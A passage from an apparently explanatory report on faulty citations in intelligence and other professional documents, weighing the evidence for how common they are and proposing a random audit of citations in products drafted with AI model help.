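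Fewer people can check the sources of intelligence products, because reporters and academics can't read classified material. The small number of published intelligence cases is therefore weak evidence that such errors are rare.

The effect of format is equally hard to isolate, because each case had other possible influences. The Chinese ship report appeared in wartime, the police were preparing for a hostile meeting, and Deloitte had a well-known name. In experiments, references made people trust an answer slightly more, but most people don't open references even when the answer is in plain text. Nobody knows how reviewers would have treated the same claims in an untidy draft.

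A random audit could estimate the unknown rate of faulty citations. ODNI already reviews samples of intelligence products against its standards, and its evaluators could also check some of the citations. If they checked 300 chosen at random and found no faults, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all citations were faulty. Recording which products a model had helped to draft would show whether faulty citations were more common in those products. Time pressure could explain some of any difference, however, because analysts may use models most when they are rushed.
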